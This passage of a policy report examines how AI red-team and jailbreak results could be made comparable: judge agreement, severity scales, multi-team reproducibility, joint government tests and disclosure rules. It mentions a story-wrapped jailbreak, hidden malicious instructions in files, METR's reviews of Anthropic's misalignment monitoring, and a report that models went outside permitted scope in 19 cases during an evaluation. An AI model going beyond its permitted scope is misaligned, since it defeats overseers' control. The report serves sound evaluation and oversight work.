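A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two raters each flag four of 100 responses but have only one in common. They agree on 94 responses, but chance alone would produce agreement on about 92, so kappa is only 0.22. Kappa can also mislead when nearly every response belongs in the same category, which led Gao to leave it out of one part of the study. The firms should therefore publish how many responses both raters flagged, how many only one flagged and how many neither did. High agreement would still not prove that the raters were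 right, since both may make the same mistakes.

The firms could also give all their raw responses to a third party that both trust. The third party could remove the firms' names, mix the responses and have one panel score them all, although raters might recognise a model by its style. If the criteria changed, it could score the old responses again without repeating the attack. The third party would need strong security, because the files might contain working malware or advice on weapons. Firm A might also refuse to reveal details of its filters.

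Rescoring cannot repair every effect of a bad judge. *ATTCK-R* points out that many automated attacks base their next message on the judge's verdicts. If the judge wrongly rejected a promising reply, the attacker may have abandoned a line of attack that would have worked, and the logs will not contain what would have happened next.

The rubric has to come first because the other remedies depend on it. Firms A and B could then have two people score every response in a small test and skip the automated judge, but they would need the judge and a calibration set for each model in a large one. The third party would be most useful if customers did not trust the firms to label their own results.

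### Putting severity on a common scale

A success rate gives the same weight to a rude joke and a working computer virus. Disagreements about severity can have large consequences. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak that affected only a narrow set of hacking tasks.

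When Anthropic released the model again, it proposed a draft scale for hacking-related jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic modelled it on CVSS and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score four things:

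- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of target or task it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The sum determines a provisional level. Assessors can raise that level if they think the scores understate the danger, for example because nobody can fix the problem soon, but they cannot lower it. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the level is CJS-0 whatever the other scores would have been.

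This last rule makes the level depend on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Before anyone else could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0. The rule is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but it makes results harder to compare. If Firm A's jailbreak rated CJS-3 in January and Firm B's rated CJS-1 in December, the difference could come entirely from better public tools. Assessors would need to record the date and the tools they used as a baseline, then rate both jailbreaks against the same baseline.

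0DIN, which handles reports of AI weaknesses, uses a score from 0 to 10 based partly on how much prohibited content a model produces (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*). A jailbreak that made a model recite a complete but widely available drug recipe could score highly on that scale but near zero on one based on what attackers gain. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed another CVSS-style system that covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (reported in Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). If several scales remain in use, readers will need to know which one produced a "high" rating to interpret it.

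Anthropic's draft includes worked examples, but examples alone did not make CVSS consistent. Before adopting any of these scales, its developers could repeat Wunder and colleagues' experiment by giving 20 jailbreak reports to 50 assessors and asking some of them to score the reports again months later. The question about attackers' existing tools may be especially hard, because the answer depends on how well an assessor knows those tools. If each level is several times more serious than the last, an error of one level would also matter more than on an ordinary scale.

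Even a consistent severity scale would be hard to combine with a success rate, because CJS grades techniques while a success rate counts goals. A single CJS-3 technique could account for all 20 of Firm B's successes. Averaging the levels would also be wrong, since one CJS-4 jailbreak is much worse than four at CJS-1. The firms could instead list each technique with its level and the number of goals it achieved.

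A common scale seems feasible within one field, such as hacking, where experts can ask what an attacker gained. That question makes less sense when a chatbot insults a teenager or encourages someone's delusions, because there may be no attacker. Experts in those harms could write their own scales, but a "high" for psychological harm would equal a "high" for hacking only if someone decided how much psychological harm is as bad as a given hack.

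## Having a second team repeat the test

Even if firms A and B use the same goals, record everything and score the responses with one rubric, they may still not know how much their success rates depend on who ran the test. To find out, they need other teams to run it too. Chemists have the same problem when two laboratories report different amounts of lead in the same water. The laboratories' customers need to know whether a gap of that size is normal for the method.

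The international standard ISO 5725 sets out how to answer this. Organisers send identical samples to several laboratories, and each laboratory measures them more than once using the same written method. The standard treats each result as the sum of three parts:

result = overall mean + laboratory effect + random error.

The random error changes every time a laboratory repeats the measurement. The laboratory effect stays the same within one laboratory but differs between laboratories, perhaps because their staff read an instruction differently. The spread of each laboratory's results shows how large the random error usually is, and the spread of the laboratories' averages shows how much the laboratory effects vary.

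### Four teams and one model

Suppose four red teams each test the same model twice. The developer leaves the model unchanged during the study, and the teams have the same attack goals, instructions, time limit and judge. Their average attack success rates are 20%, 24%, 30% and 34%. The standard deviation between a team's own runs is 2 percentage points.

The variance (the standard deviation squared) of the four averages is 38.7. Random error accounts for a little of this. Its variance is 4 for a single run and 2 for an average of two runs, so

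between-team variance = 38.7 − 2 = 36.7, a standard deviation of about 6.1 points

total variance of a single result = 36.7 + 4 = 40.7, a standard deviation of about 6.4 points.

If two teams each test the same model once, their results must differ by more than about 18 points before the difference exceeds the method's own noise at the 95% level. One result has a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so the difference between two independent results has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 9 points. The 18-point limit is 1.96 times that, because 95% of such differences fall within 1.96 standard deviations of zero.

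The 16-point gap between Firm A's 4% and Firm B's 20% would fall short of the threshold. This may be unfair to Firm A, because success rates near zero have less room to vary than rates near 27%. Organisers should therefore repeat the study on a model that rarely fails and on one that often does, as chemists do with samples of low and high concentration.

Four teams also give only a rough estimate of the limit. If team effects follow a normal distribution, the true limit could plausibly be from 11 to 65 points. With twelve teams and the same spread, the range would narrow to between 13 and 30 points. Studies under ISO 5725 commonly use 8 to 15 laboratories.

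Extra runs by one team are a poor substitute for extra teams. The average of eight runs by one team would still have a standard deviation of about 6.1 points, because every run would include the same team effect. The average of one run by each of eight teams would have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points.

For a customer choosing between two models, a cheaper remedy is to have one team test both. The team effect would then be in both results and largely cancel, reducing the limit to 2.8 × 2, or about 6 points. This works only if the team is equally good at attacking both models. A team that specialises in one kind of jailbreak may find unusually many failures in a model vulnerable to it.

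The between-team figure also depends on what the teams share. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions alone can change success rates, so teams that write their own instructions will probably differ more than teams given a common set. In their own experiment, they fixed the random seeds and mostly set the temperature to zero. This helps others check the work, but a rerun under those settings would hide most of the random error and would not show what a different team would find.

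Agreement between teams doesn't show that their answer is right. ISO 5725 treats closeness to an accepted reference value as a separate property, called trueness. If all four teams use a judge that misses half the successful attacks, they may agree closely on a rate that is far too low. A model with planted weaknesses, like the system proposed for testing applicants, could supply a reference value.

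### Tests that several governments ran

The closest real examples come from an international network of government AI institutes. In late 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on the same public tests. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives their results.

One test, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems with a single correct answer. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples before each problem, and the US and Singapore used the same eight. Singapore nevertheless measured 89.9% accuracy, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The institutes then shared their code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how their programs extracted the final answer from each response and to limits on response length. Correcting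 Singapore's figure to 96.2% reduced the standard deviation across the three institutes from about 3.4 percentage points to 0.9.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The UK scored 73.3 out of 100, Singapore 77.5 and the US 82.7. The US asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its prompt. The scores differed because the institutes chose to give the model different amounts of help, not because of a bug.

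Neither test involved an attack. But if expert teams can get results more than six points apart on school mathematics, the results of red teams, which also have to invent attacks and judge harm, could easily differ by more.

In a more thorough repeat in 2026, the Singapore and Korea institutes each built their own software to run the same 12 scenarios on the same three models (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). In one scenario, an assistant had to send outside partners a summary of a meeting without revealing that its employer was considering suing them. Each institute ran every scenario ten times per model. A run counted as fully correct if the assistant completed every part of the task, and fully safe if it passed every applicable check on its handling of sensitive data.

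| Scenarios | Model | Fully correct, Singapore | Fully correct, Korea | Fully safe, Singapore | Fully safe, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 38% | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Singapore's six | B | 58% | 35% | 100% | 98% |
| Singapore's six | C | 50% | 43% | 55% | 47% |
| Korea's six | A | 71% | 70% | 46% | 40% |
| Korea's six | B | 75% | 67% | 60% | 53% |
| Korea's six | C | 65% | 50% | 37% | 38% |

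Both institutes found Model B the safest on both sets of scenarios. Their safety figures differed by at most eight points, which chance could easily explain because each figure came from only 50 to 60 runs. Correctness was less consistent. On Singapore's scenarios, Model B completed tasks most often in Singapore's runs and least often in Korea's, a 23-point gap that chance alone would rarely produce.

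The Singapore and Korean institutes deliberately let their set-ups differ, so nobody can say exactly what caused any difference in their results. Singapore used simulated or locally installed tools, while Korea connected some assistants to live services. They also handled the simulated user differently. A language model played the user, and in about 5% of Singapore's runs it started behaving like the assistant, although most of those conversations recovered.

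Part of another gap comes from the counting rules. When Singapore ran Korea's scenarios, it stopped 17 runs that reached its step limit and excluded them from its percentages. Korea used a different limit and stopped none. Eight of the 17 runs involved Model C. If Singapore had counted those eight as failures, its figure for Model C's fully correct runs would have been 57% instead of 65%, and the gap with Korea would have shrunk from 15 points to 7.

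A safety score can also be high because the assistant never reached the risky step. When Korea ran its own scenarios on Model C, 19% of the safety checks did not apply, compared with 3% when Singapore ran the same scenarios. Baek and colleagues excluded such checks from the safety scores and reported how often they occurred. Without that rate, a reader could mistake an assistant that fails early for a careful one.

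The exercise probably understates how much two unconnected teams would differ. Both institutes used the same judge model and the same criteria for each task, so differences between judges could not add to the spread. The scenarios also covered routine work, although one simulated customer pressed for confidential information. The results therefore can't provide a between-team standard deviation for an attack success rate.

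*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise that was a partial repeat. The UK, the European Commission's AI Office and Australia tested how well two open models could solve hacking puzzles. They first agreed on a baseline, with ten attempts per puzzle and the same limits and tools. Each then changed different settings to measure their effects. This divided the work, but the exercise examined the effects of settings more than differences between the institutes.

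It also provides evidence on random error. In one set of 79 puzzles, each model's results varied on about half, which it solved on some attempts and failed on others. Uncertainty about the average fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Every team that repeats a flawed test could get the same low scores and wrongly blame the models. In the same set, the instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. Both models failed another puzzle every time, apparently because the test environment could not download a file that a normal browser could open.

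### Exercises that shared only the model

In another joint exercise, the US and UK institutes published results in November 2024 for the same version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had run "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Such tests can cover more risks than one institute could alone, but because neither institute repeated the other's tests, they don't show whether either would have reproduced the other's numbers.

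In the 2025 exercise, the network also tested whether AI assistants would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. This part did include attacks, such as malicious instructions hidden in files. Singapore ran the tests once for each model in each of nine languages, and institutes from the other countries labelled many of the results. Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's labels for the English tasks, but this check was closer to repeating the scoring than repeating the attacks.

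The languages are hard to compare because different teams labelled different ones. One model's pass rate ranged from about 33% to 57% across languages, but Seah and colleagues report that some annotators forced a pass or fail where others marked a case as impossible to assess. A gap between two languages could therefore partly reflect differences between annotators. To separate those differences from the model's performance, several teams would have to label the same responses in each language.

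In the best-known exchange between companies, too, only one company ran each test. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic carried out what Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes as simultaneous assessments of each other's models, each using its own tests. OpenAI (2025) ran its tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and reported the results alongside those for four of its own models. It said it was not aiming for exact comparisons, because differences in access and its familiarity with its own models made fair ones difficult.

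OpenAI's jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations. The Claude models scored slightly worse than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. But OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that mistakes by the automated judge explained most of the gap. The judge made mistakes on every model, but more often on Claude. For example, one request was for ways a landlord could discriminate against tenants without saying so. The judge accepted a blunt refusal from Sonnet 4 but failed Opus 4 for a response that gave only lawful advice that applied equally to every applicant.

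OpenAI might have missed this if it had tested only its own models, whose refusals the judge handled better. Running a test on an unfamiliar model can therefore reveal faults in the test, even without a second team.

The companies agreed on some broad patterns. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, both found reasoning models more resistant to jailbreaks than general chat models such as GPT-4.1. When different tests lead to the same conclusion, it is less likely to be an artifact of one method. But this agreement doesn't show how much a second team's number would differ if it repeated the same test.

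The results for o4-mini also show why readers should not treat different tests as repeats. OpenAI found o4-mini generally robust to jailbreaks, but Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) groups it with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse. Both findings can be true, because a model can resist a disguised request and still help too readily with a plain one.

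### Whether penetration testers have tried it

Under CBEST and TIBER-EU, each bank normally has one team of testers. The bank's next test uses different scenarios, so it does not repeat the earlier one.

A single literature search turned up no study in which two professional teams independently ran penetration tests on the same organisation, under CBEST or otherwise. The search was too narrow to rule one out, and banks and testing companies would probably keep such results confidential. The closest evidence is the university experiment in which ten professionals attacked one network and found mostly different weaknesses. They worked as individuals, so the experiment doesn't show how much two full teams would differ.

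*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022) compared techniques for finding weaknesses. It resembles a repeat test because each participating student spent three hours attacking the same medical-records application, but it was not designed to measure how far testers agreed.

*From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) reports three independent runs of each AI penetration-testing agent on the same targets. Combining the runs barely changed the ranking of the agents. For some agents it greatly increased the share of known weaknesses found, but for others it mainly added false alarms. The effect could differ greatly between two agents built on the same language model, so the software around the model also matters. These results are evidence about repeatability, since each agent was compared with itself.

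Software testers have a method for using the overlap between two teams. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) describes two groups that test a program independently and count the errors that both found. If one group found 20 weaknesses, the other found 15 and they had 10 in common, the first group found two thirds of the second group's list. Assuming that it also found two thirds of all the weaknesses, the total is

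N = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30.

The two groups found 25 different weaknesses between them, so about five remain undiscovered. The estimate is usually too low if some weaknesses are much easier to find than others, because both groups will find the easy ones and their lists will overlap more. Red teams could use this method for a fixed set of AI failures, but they would first have to agree on when two jailbreaks count as the same weakness.

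### Objections to a second team

Repeating a test takes a lot of time and money. Under the investment-scam threat model, one test takes 160 hours of work and up to $1,000 in other expenses, so a study in which four teams each ran it twice would need 1,280 hours and up to $8,000. But the organisers would not have to repeat the study for every model. It measures the noise in the method, which sets a limit on how far two results should differ, and they could apply that limit to later tests until the procedure or the models changed substantially. For an important decision, they could hire one extra team. If its result differed from the original by more than the limit, they would know to look for a mistake or a change in the system.

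Developers may also refuse to give several outside teams access, especially with safeguards switched off. The organisers could measure how much the method's results vary on a model that anyone can download, as the governments did in their 2024 pilot and in the hacking tests. That measurement might not carry over to a hosted product, where results could also vary because one team loses its accounts early while another avoids detection.

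Sharing successful attacks with another team also creates a risk that they will leak. The second team needs the exact prompts only to confirm particular failures, and it could do that on the first team's computers. To check a success rate, it can write its own attacks for the same goals. This is a harder test of the method, because the two results will also depend on each team's skill at inventing attacks.

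Repeating a hacking test is risky even if no information leaks, because each run gives the agent another chance to go outside the permitted scope. OpenAI reports that models did this in 19 cases during a UK AI Security Institute evaluation that began in July 2026. Two cases involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others involved another developer's models. The second team could use a more tightly closed environment, but it would then be running a slightly different test. Where the danger is serious, it may be better for the second team to rescore the existing logs, although this checks only the scoring.

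The hardest problem to avoid is that people learn from the first test. The developer may fix the weaknesses the first team found, and testers who have read the first report will know where to look. Most of this can be prevented if both teams test the same frozen version of the model at the same time and neither sees the other's results before finishing.

Afterwards, the teams should compare their code and logs, which is how the three institutes found the cause of their disagreement over GSM8K. The teams should publish both the original and the corrected results. The institutes got a standard deviation of 0.9 points only after debugging their software together. A customer reading reports from two firms that have never compared code and logs should expect a spread closer to the original 3.4 points, or a larger one if the firms also wrote their own attacks.

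## Reporting results and recognising those of others

Banks do not normally publish the results of their threat-led tests, because a full report would show criminals how to break in. Other banks and the public read yearly summaries that name no firm, and an authority in another country may receive only a signed statement that the test followed the rules. Firms A and B want to tell their customers much more, but a full account of a successful jailbreak can also help criminals.

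### What a bank reports after a test

Under TIBER-EU, the bank combines the reports of its attackers and defenders into a test summary for the authority. The ECB lists 15 items the summary must contain, including the scope and the reasons for leaving anything out, the flags the testers did and did not capture, any help ("leg-ups") they received, what the defenders detected, and the root causes of successful attacks. In a separate remediation plan, the bank describes each repair, its priority and expected completion date, who is responsible for it, and the risk of not making it. Both documents are due within eight weeks of the test manager's assessment of the attackers' and defenders' reports. The test manager can ask for versions without sensitive details such as machine names.

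The ECB describes a test of a bank as a snapshot that should help the bank learn, and says that it does not end in a "pass or fail". A bank that cannot fail the test has less reason to hide its weaknesses from the testers.

In its latest summary of CBEST results, the Bank of England (2025) advises firms to check that their repairs work and reduce their exposure. AI developers could easily skip this check. Suppose all 20 successful attacks on Firm B's model used the same jailbreak, which hides the harmful request in a fictional story. Firm B could block those 20 prompts and close all 20 findings, but the jailbreak might still work with a different story. Before reporting a repair, Firm B should have testers try new prompts that use the same jailbreak.

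### Three years of CBEST summaries

The Bank of England's 2025 summary covers 13 tests. Testers exploited weak or badly stored passwords, accounts with more access than they needed, unpatched systems, and networks without enough internal barriers. At some firms, helpdesk staff did little or nothing to check who was contacting them. At others, poorly tuned monitoring made the attack harder to detect early.

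The regulators also mapped the attacks to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue for the first time. They counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. In ATT&CK, a tactic is a broad aim, such as getting into a network, and the catalogue lists far fewer than 469, so the regulators presumably counted each time testers achieved one. They did not report how many attempts failed, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. If the total rose to 600 next year, the cause could be weaker security at the banks, more tests, more persistent testers or a finer way of counting.

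The catalogue's shared names are more useful than the total, because regulators in other countries can use them to describe the same technique. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a similar catalogue of attacks on AI systems, whose names could be used the same way in summaries of AI tests.

The Bank of England's 2023 summary and the Bank of England's 2024 summary describe much the same problems.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
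|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | Not given | Not given | 13 |
| Access | Critical systems without strong authentication | Weak passwords, excessive access | Weak passwords, excessive access |
| Networks | Too few internal barriers | Too few internal barriers | Too few internal barriers |
| Detection | Missing logs or logs kept too briefly | Poorly tuned monitoring | Poorly tuned monitoring |
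| Examples of good practice found in tests | Yes | No | No |
| Firms' scores for running threat intelligence | Among the lowest | Among the lowest | Highest for most firms |

The firms that CBEST tests change from year to year, so most of those in the 2025 summary were probably not in the 2024 one. Even if the summaries report the same basic weaknesses every year, each is therefore weak evidence about whether earlier participants repaired their systems.

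Testers also look for the easiest way in. If one account in 10,000 has a weak password, a bank with 50,000 accounts has about five, and a tester may need only one. A bank could greatly improve its passwords overall and still lose a flag because of the few weak ones that remain.

The regulators could learn more by counting the firms that had each weakness. Suppose ten of 13 firms stored passwords in plain text one year and five of 13 the next. Both years' summaries could call this a common weakness, and readers would miss the fall. The counts would still need careful interpretation, because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large between two similar groups about one time in nine. Comparing each firm with its own previous test would be more informative, and the regulators could publish the combined result without naming any firm.

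For now, the summaries show that large financial firms still have basic weaknesses that a skilled attacker can exploit. Other firms can use the summaries to decide what to check, but not to tell whether CBEST has made the sector more secure.

The scores for threat intelligence are even harder to interpret. Firms use a tool from CREST to assess their own ability to collect and use information about attackers. In 2025 their average scores beat their targets in all four areas. The regulators treat the high score for day-to-day intelligence work as a sign of advanced capabilities, including well-established ways of detecting threats. Yet in the same summary they report that some firms were slow to detect the simulated attacks. Both could be true, since a bank can know a lot about criminal groups and still fail to notice one on its network. But the firms may also have set easy targets or scored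 themselves generously.

The change since 2024 is also weak evidence of improvement. Different firms took part, and one of the tool's four areas, "resilience", has become "functional management", so the questions may have changed. The scores AI developers publish for their own safety procedures will be similarly weak evidence unless someone else checks them.

### Accepting another authority's test

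Suppose a Dutch bank also has a large business in Italy. Authorities in both countries want to know that it can withstand an attack, but two separate tests would double the cost and the risk to live systems. TIBER-EU and DORA allow mutual recognition, which means the Italian authority can accept a test led by the Dutch one.

At the end of the test, the Dutch authority signs an attestation, a statement that the test met the core requirements. The ECB requires it to give:

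- the dates of the test and the number of days of active attack
- the functions in scope, and any that the testers did not reach
- other entities and technology suppliers that took part
- whether the bank used its own staff as testers
- whether the intelligence provider and testers met the required standards
- other authorities involved, and the documents that the signing authority examined.

These fields do not include the flags captured or the weaknesses found. If the authorities have agreed to share results, the bank also sends the Italian authority its test summary and remediation plan.

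The Italian authority relies mainly on the judgement of the Dutch test manager, who approved the scenarios and would have refused an attestation if the bank had cheated. The authority still has to check that the test covered what it cares about, because even an excellent test of the bank's Dutch mortgage business would provide little evidence about the bank's payment system in Milan.

To avoid this problem, the two authorities can plan a joint test. One leads, and the other can take part in decisions or observe. Even an observer receives the scope document, the summary, the remediation plan and the attestation. Joint tests take more coordination, so the ECB recommends limiting the number of authorities and giving each a defined role.

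#### National versions and duplicated tests

National versions of TIBER-EU differ in ways that an attestation may not show. Each country can decide which sectors to include and can add its own guidance and meetings. Some authorities include a bank's supervisors throughout the test, while others formally exclude them. A bank might be less open about its weaknesses when its supervisors are present, so two tests with similar attestations could differ in how candid the banks were. No one has measured whether this happens.

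The ECB limits this variation by running a centre that checks whether national versions follow the framework and are compatible with one another. DORA reduces it further by making the central requirements law. However, DORA's mutual recognition applies between EU authorities. UK regulators say they can use CBEST jointly with authorities elsewhere, but this has to be arranged for each test.

The ECB gives duplicated work as one of its reasons for having a common framework, warning that several incompatible frameworks could be a substantial burden on banks and produce inconsistent results. The warning does not include a count of duplicated tests or an estimate of the money that recognition has saved. The ECB also cites the cost of a test as a reason to hold one only about every three years.

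A shortage of qualified testers would make duplication more expensive. UK regulators add to the demand for different suppliers by strongly encouraging banks to change providers between CBEST tests, and will question any bank that does not. They want a range of techniques and less dependence on one company. Rotation also makes a bank's results harder to compare from one test to the next, because the new team may be stronger or weaker than the old one. AI developers would currently find it difficult to rotate testers if they had to use companies accredited under CREST's new standard for testing AI, since the first four qualified only in November 2026.

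#### A properly run test is not a ranking

If the Dutch bank and a French bank each have an attestation, the Italian authority can accept that both underwent a serious test, but it cannot rank them by the flags they lost, because each test was tailored to its own bank.

AI regulators could use attestations in the same way. If an American evaluator tested Firm A's model under agreed rules, a European authority might accept the results instead of repeating the test. The evaluator would have to identify the exact version of the model and its safeguards, and the attestation should lapse when either changes substantially. The European authority would also need to check that the test covered the harms its own law addresses.

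That would save time and limit how many people handle dangerous material, but it would not make Firm A's 4% comparable with Firm B's 20%. Developers might still advertise an attestation as proof of safety, so it should state plainly what it covers.

### What AI developers must do in December 2026

The largest developers in the United States have made voluntary commitments under the White House Accord. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

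Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. They have set no date for the auditors to finish.

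These deadlines do not require the auditors to use the same method. The minimum standards are internal, so each company could write its own. Desai points out that customers need to know which safeguards an auditor examined and which it left out, but the deadlines do not specify what the companies must tell customers.

Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports on a second American arrangement, a framework the government completed in August for assessing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. The framework does not measure resistance to jailbreaks.

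These tests could come close to a common method, because one government would assess several companies' models, but it has not published the framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, and that the process for deciding which models qualify may be classified. A source told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Models with downloadable weights appear to be outside the framework, so even if the government released its results, a customer could not use them to compare an open model with a closed one.

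The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to report on their models' risks to the European Commission's AI Office and, with some exceptions, to use independent outside evaluators. The code calls for rigorous and reproducible evaluations but does not set a standard list of attack goals, number of attempts or judge.

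Members of Congress have proposed a larger role for the US government in two measures, neither of which is law. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement quoted in Nolan's newsletter that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Transformer reported in December 2026 that a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

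| Arrangement | Force | Who checks | Common method |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | An auditor hired by each company | None required |
| US tests of hacking ability | Voluntary | Government officials | Possibly, but unpublished |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act is binding; the code is voluntary | The AI Office, usually with outside evaluators | Standardised protocols, but no single test |
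| Bills in Congress | Proposals only | A federal regulator | Would depend on the regulator |

Government evaluators could make results more comparable if the same team tested every company's models with the same goals and effort. Placing officials inside each company would not be enough, because an official who had spent a year at Firm A might know its safeguards far better than a colleague knew Firm B's, and the two could run quite different tests.

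### What readers miss when evidence is secret

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) examines the risk that the company's models could cause a catastrophe. It covers three dangers, one of which is misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic argues that the risk from misalignment is low, partly because its models have limited ability to act in secret and its monitoring would probably catch some of the harm. The public version leaves out some material.

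METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, read the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the company's safeguards or training. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

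Someone who read only the public version could therefore reach the same conclusion as METR for a less reliable reason. The difference will matter when Anthropic builds a more capable model. If good monitoring kept the risk low, it might keep it low for the new model too, but if the old model wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, its safety record is little evidence that the new one will be safe.

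METR's access was also limited, because its reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have removed passages or stopped publication, but it removed nothing. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company and says its conclusions did not change. The right to stop publication is a problem even when a company doesn't use it, because readers cannot know whether companies have stopped other reviews.

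For two assessments published in November, METR had much more access. One concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

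METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. It listed in a table which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This lets readers see how much they are taking on trust, though they still cannot check METR's reasoning. Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

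The companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is an example of what private evidence can add. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But after seeing the private report and other internal data, it thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

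These were broad assessments of risk, but missing evidence can also distort an attack success rate. Suppose Firm A tests 120 goals and withholds the results for 20 that concern biological weapons. It reports four successes on the other 100, or 4%. If none of the withheld attacks succeeded, the rate for all 120 goals is 3.3%. If they all succeeded, it is 20%, the same as Firm B's. Readers can work out this range only if they know that 20 results are missing.

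### Secrecy, publication and a middle course

There are strong reasons to keep the attacks themselves secret. Anyone with an account may be able to paste a published jailbreak into a chatbot, whereas a criminal who reads about a weakness in a bank's internal network still has to get into that network. Many weaknesses in AI models cannot be fully fixed, so the danger may also last longer. And the responses to successful attacks can contain malware or advice on weapons.

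Secrecy can also encourage candour. A developer that expects every finding to appear in the news has more reason to narrow the scope of its test. CHECK clients suspected other organisations of doing this even though results were not published.

However, outsiders need to see a test to correct it. Chouldechova and colleagues found harmless requests in *JailbreakRadar* because they could read the list. Customers also need published results to choose between products, and a developer whose model does badly has more reason to improve it if customers can see the result. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group quoted by Nolan, makes a similar complaint about the unpublished US framework: "If only tech companies know what’s in the rulebook, it doesn’t work".

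Omitting names from a yearly summary would not conceal the identities of AI developers as it does those of financial firms. Readers of the 2025 CBEST summary can't easily guess which 13 firms took part, because the UK has many banks, insurers and asset managers. Only six companies are committed to the Accord's deadlines, so if a regulator wrote that one developer's image generator had failed badly, many readers could guess which company it meant. Removing enough detail to prevent this would leave very little information in the summary.

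The reasons for secrecy apply mainly to exact prompts, harmful responses and details of safeguards. They are much weaker for the number of goals, the testers' hours or the judge's error rates. A developer could therefore give the full record to a supervisor and publish a summary in a standard form.

| | Published summary | Full record for the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| System | Product, version and test dates | System prompt, filters and settings |
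| Scope | Harms included, harms left out and who decided | Exact attack goals |
| Attack | Threat model, hours, money and attempts per goal | Every prompt and response |
| Scoring | Success criteria and the judge's error rates | Human labels and disputed responses |
| Result | Successes and total goals for each harm, with the uncertainty | Result of every attempt |
| Testers | Who they were, who paid them and their score on planted weaknesses | Contracts and commercial ties |
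| Other tests | How many teams tested the same version | Their reports |
| Missing evidence | Number of results withheld, why, and whether they affect the conclusion | The withheld evidence |
| Repairs | Number of weaknesses repaired, retested and still open | Remediation plan |

The line on missing evidence could use standard wording. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covers all four companies with one short statement that no further redacted information was important to METR's conclusions unless the report notes otherwise. The tester should write this line, and the developer should have no right to remove it.

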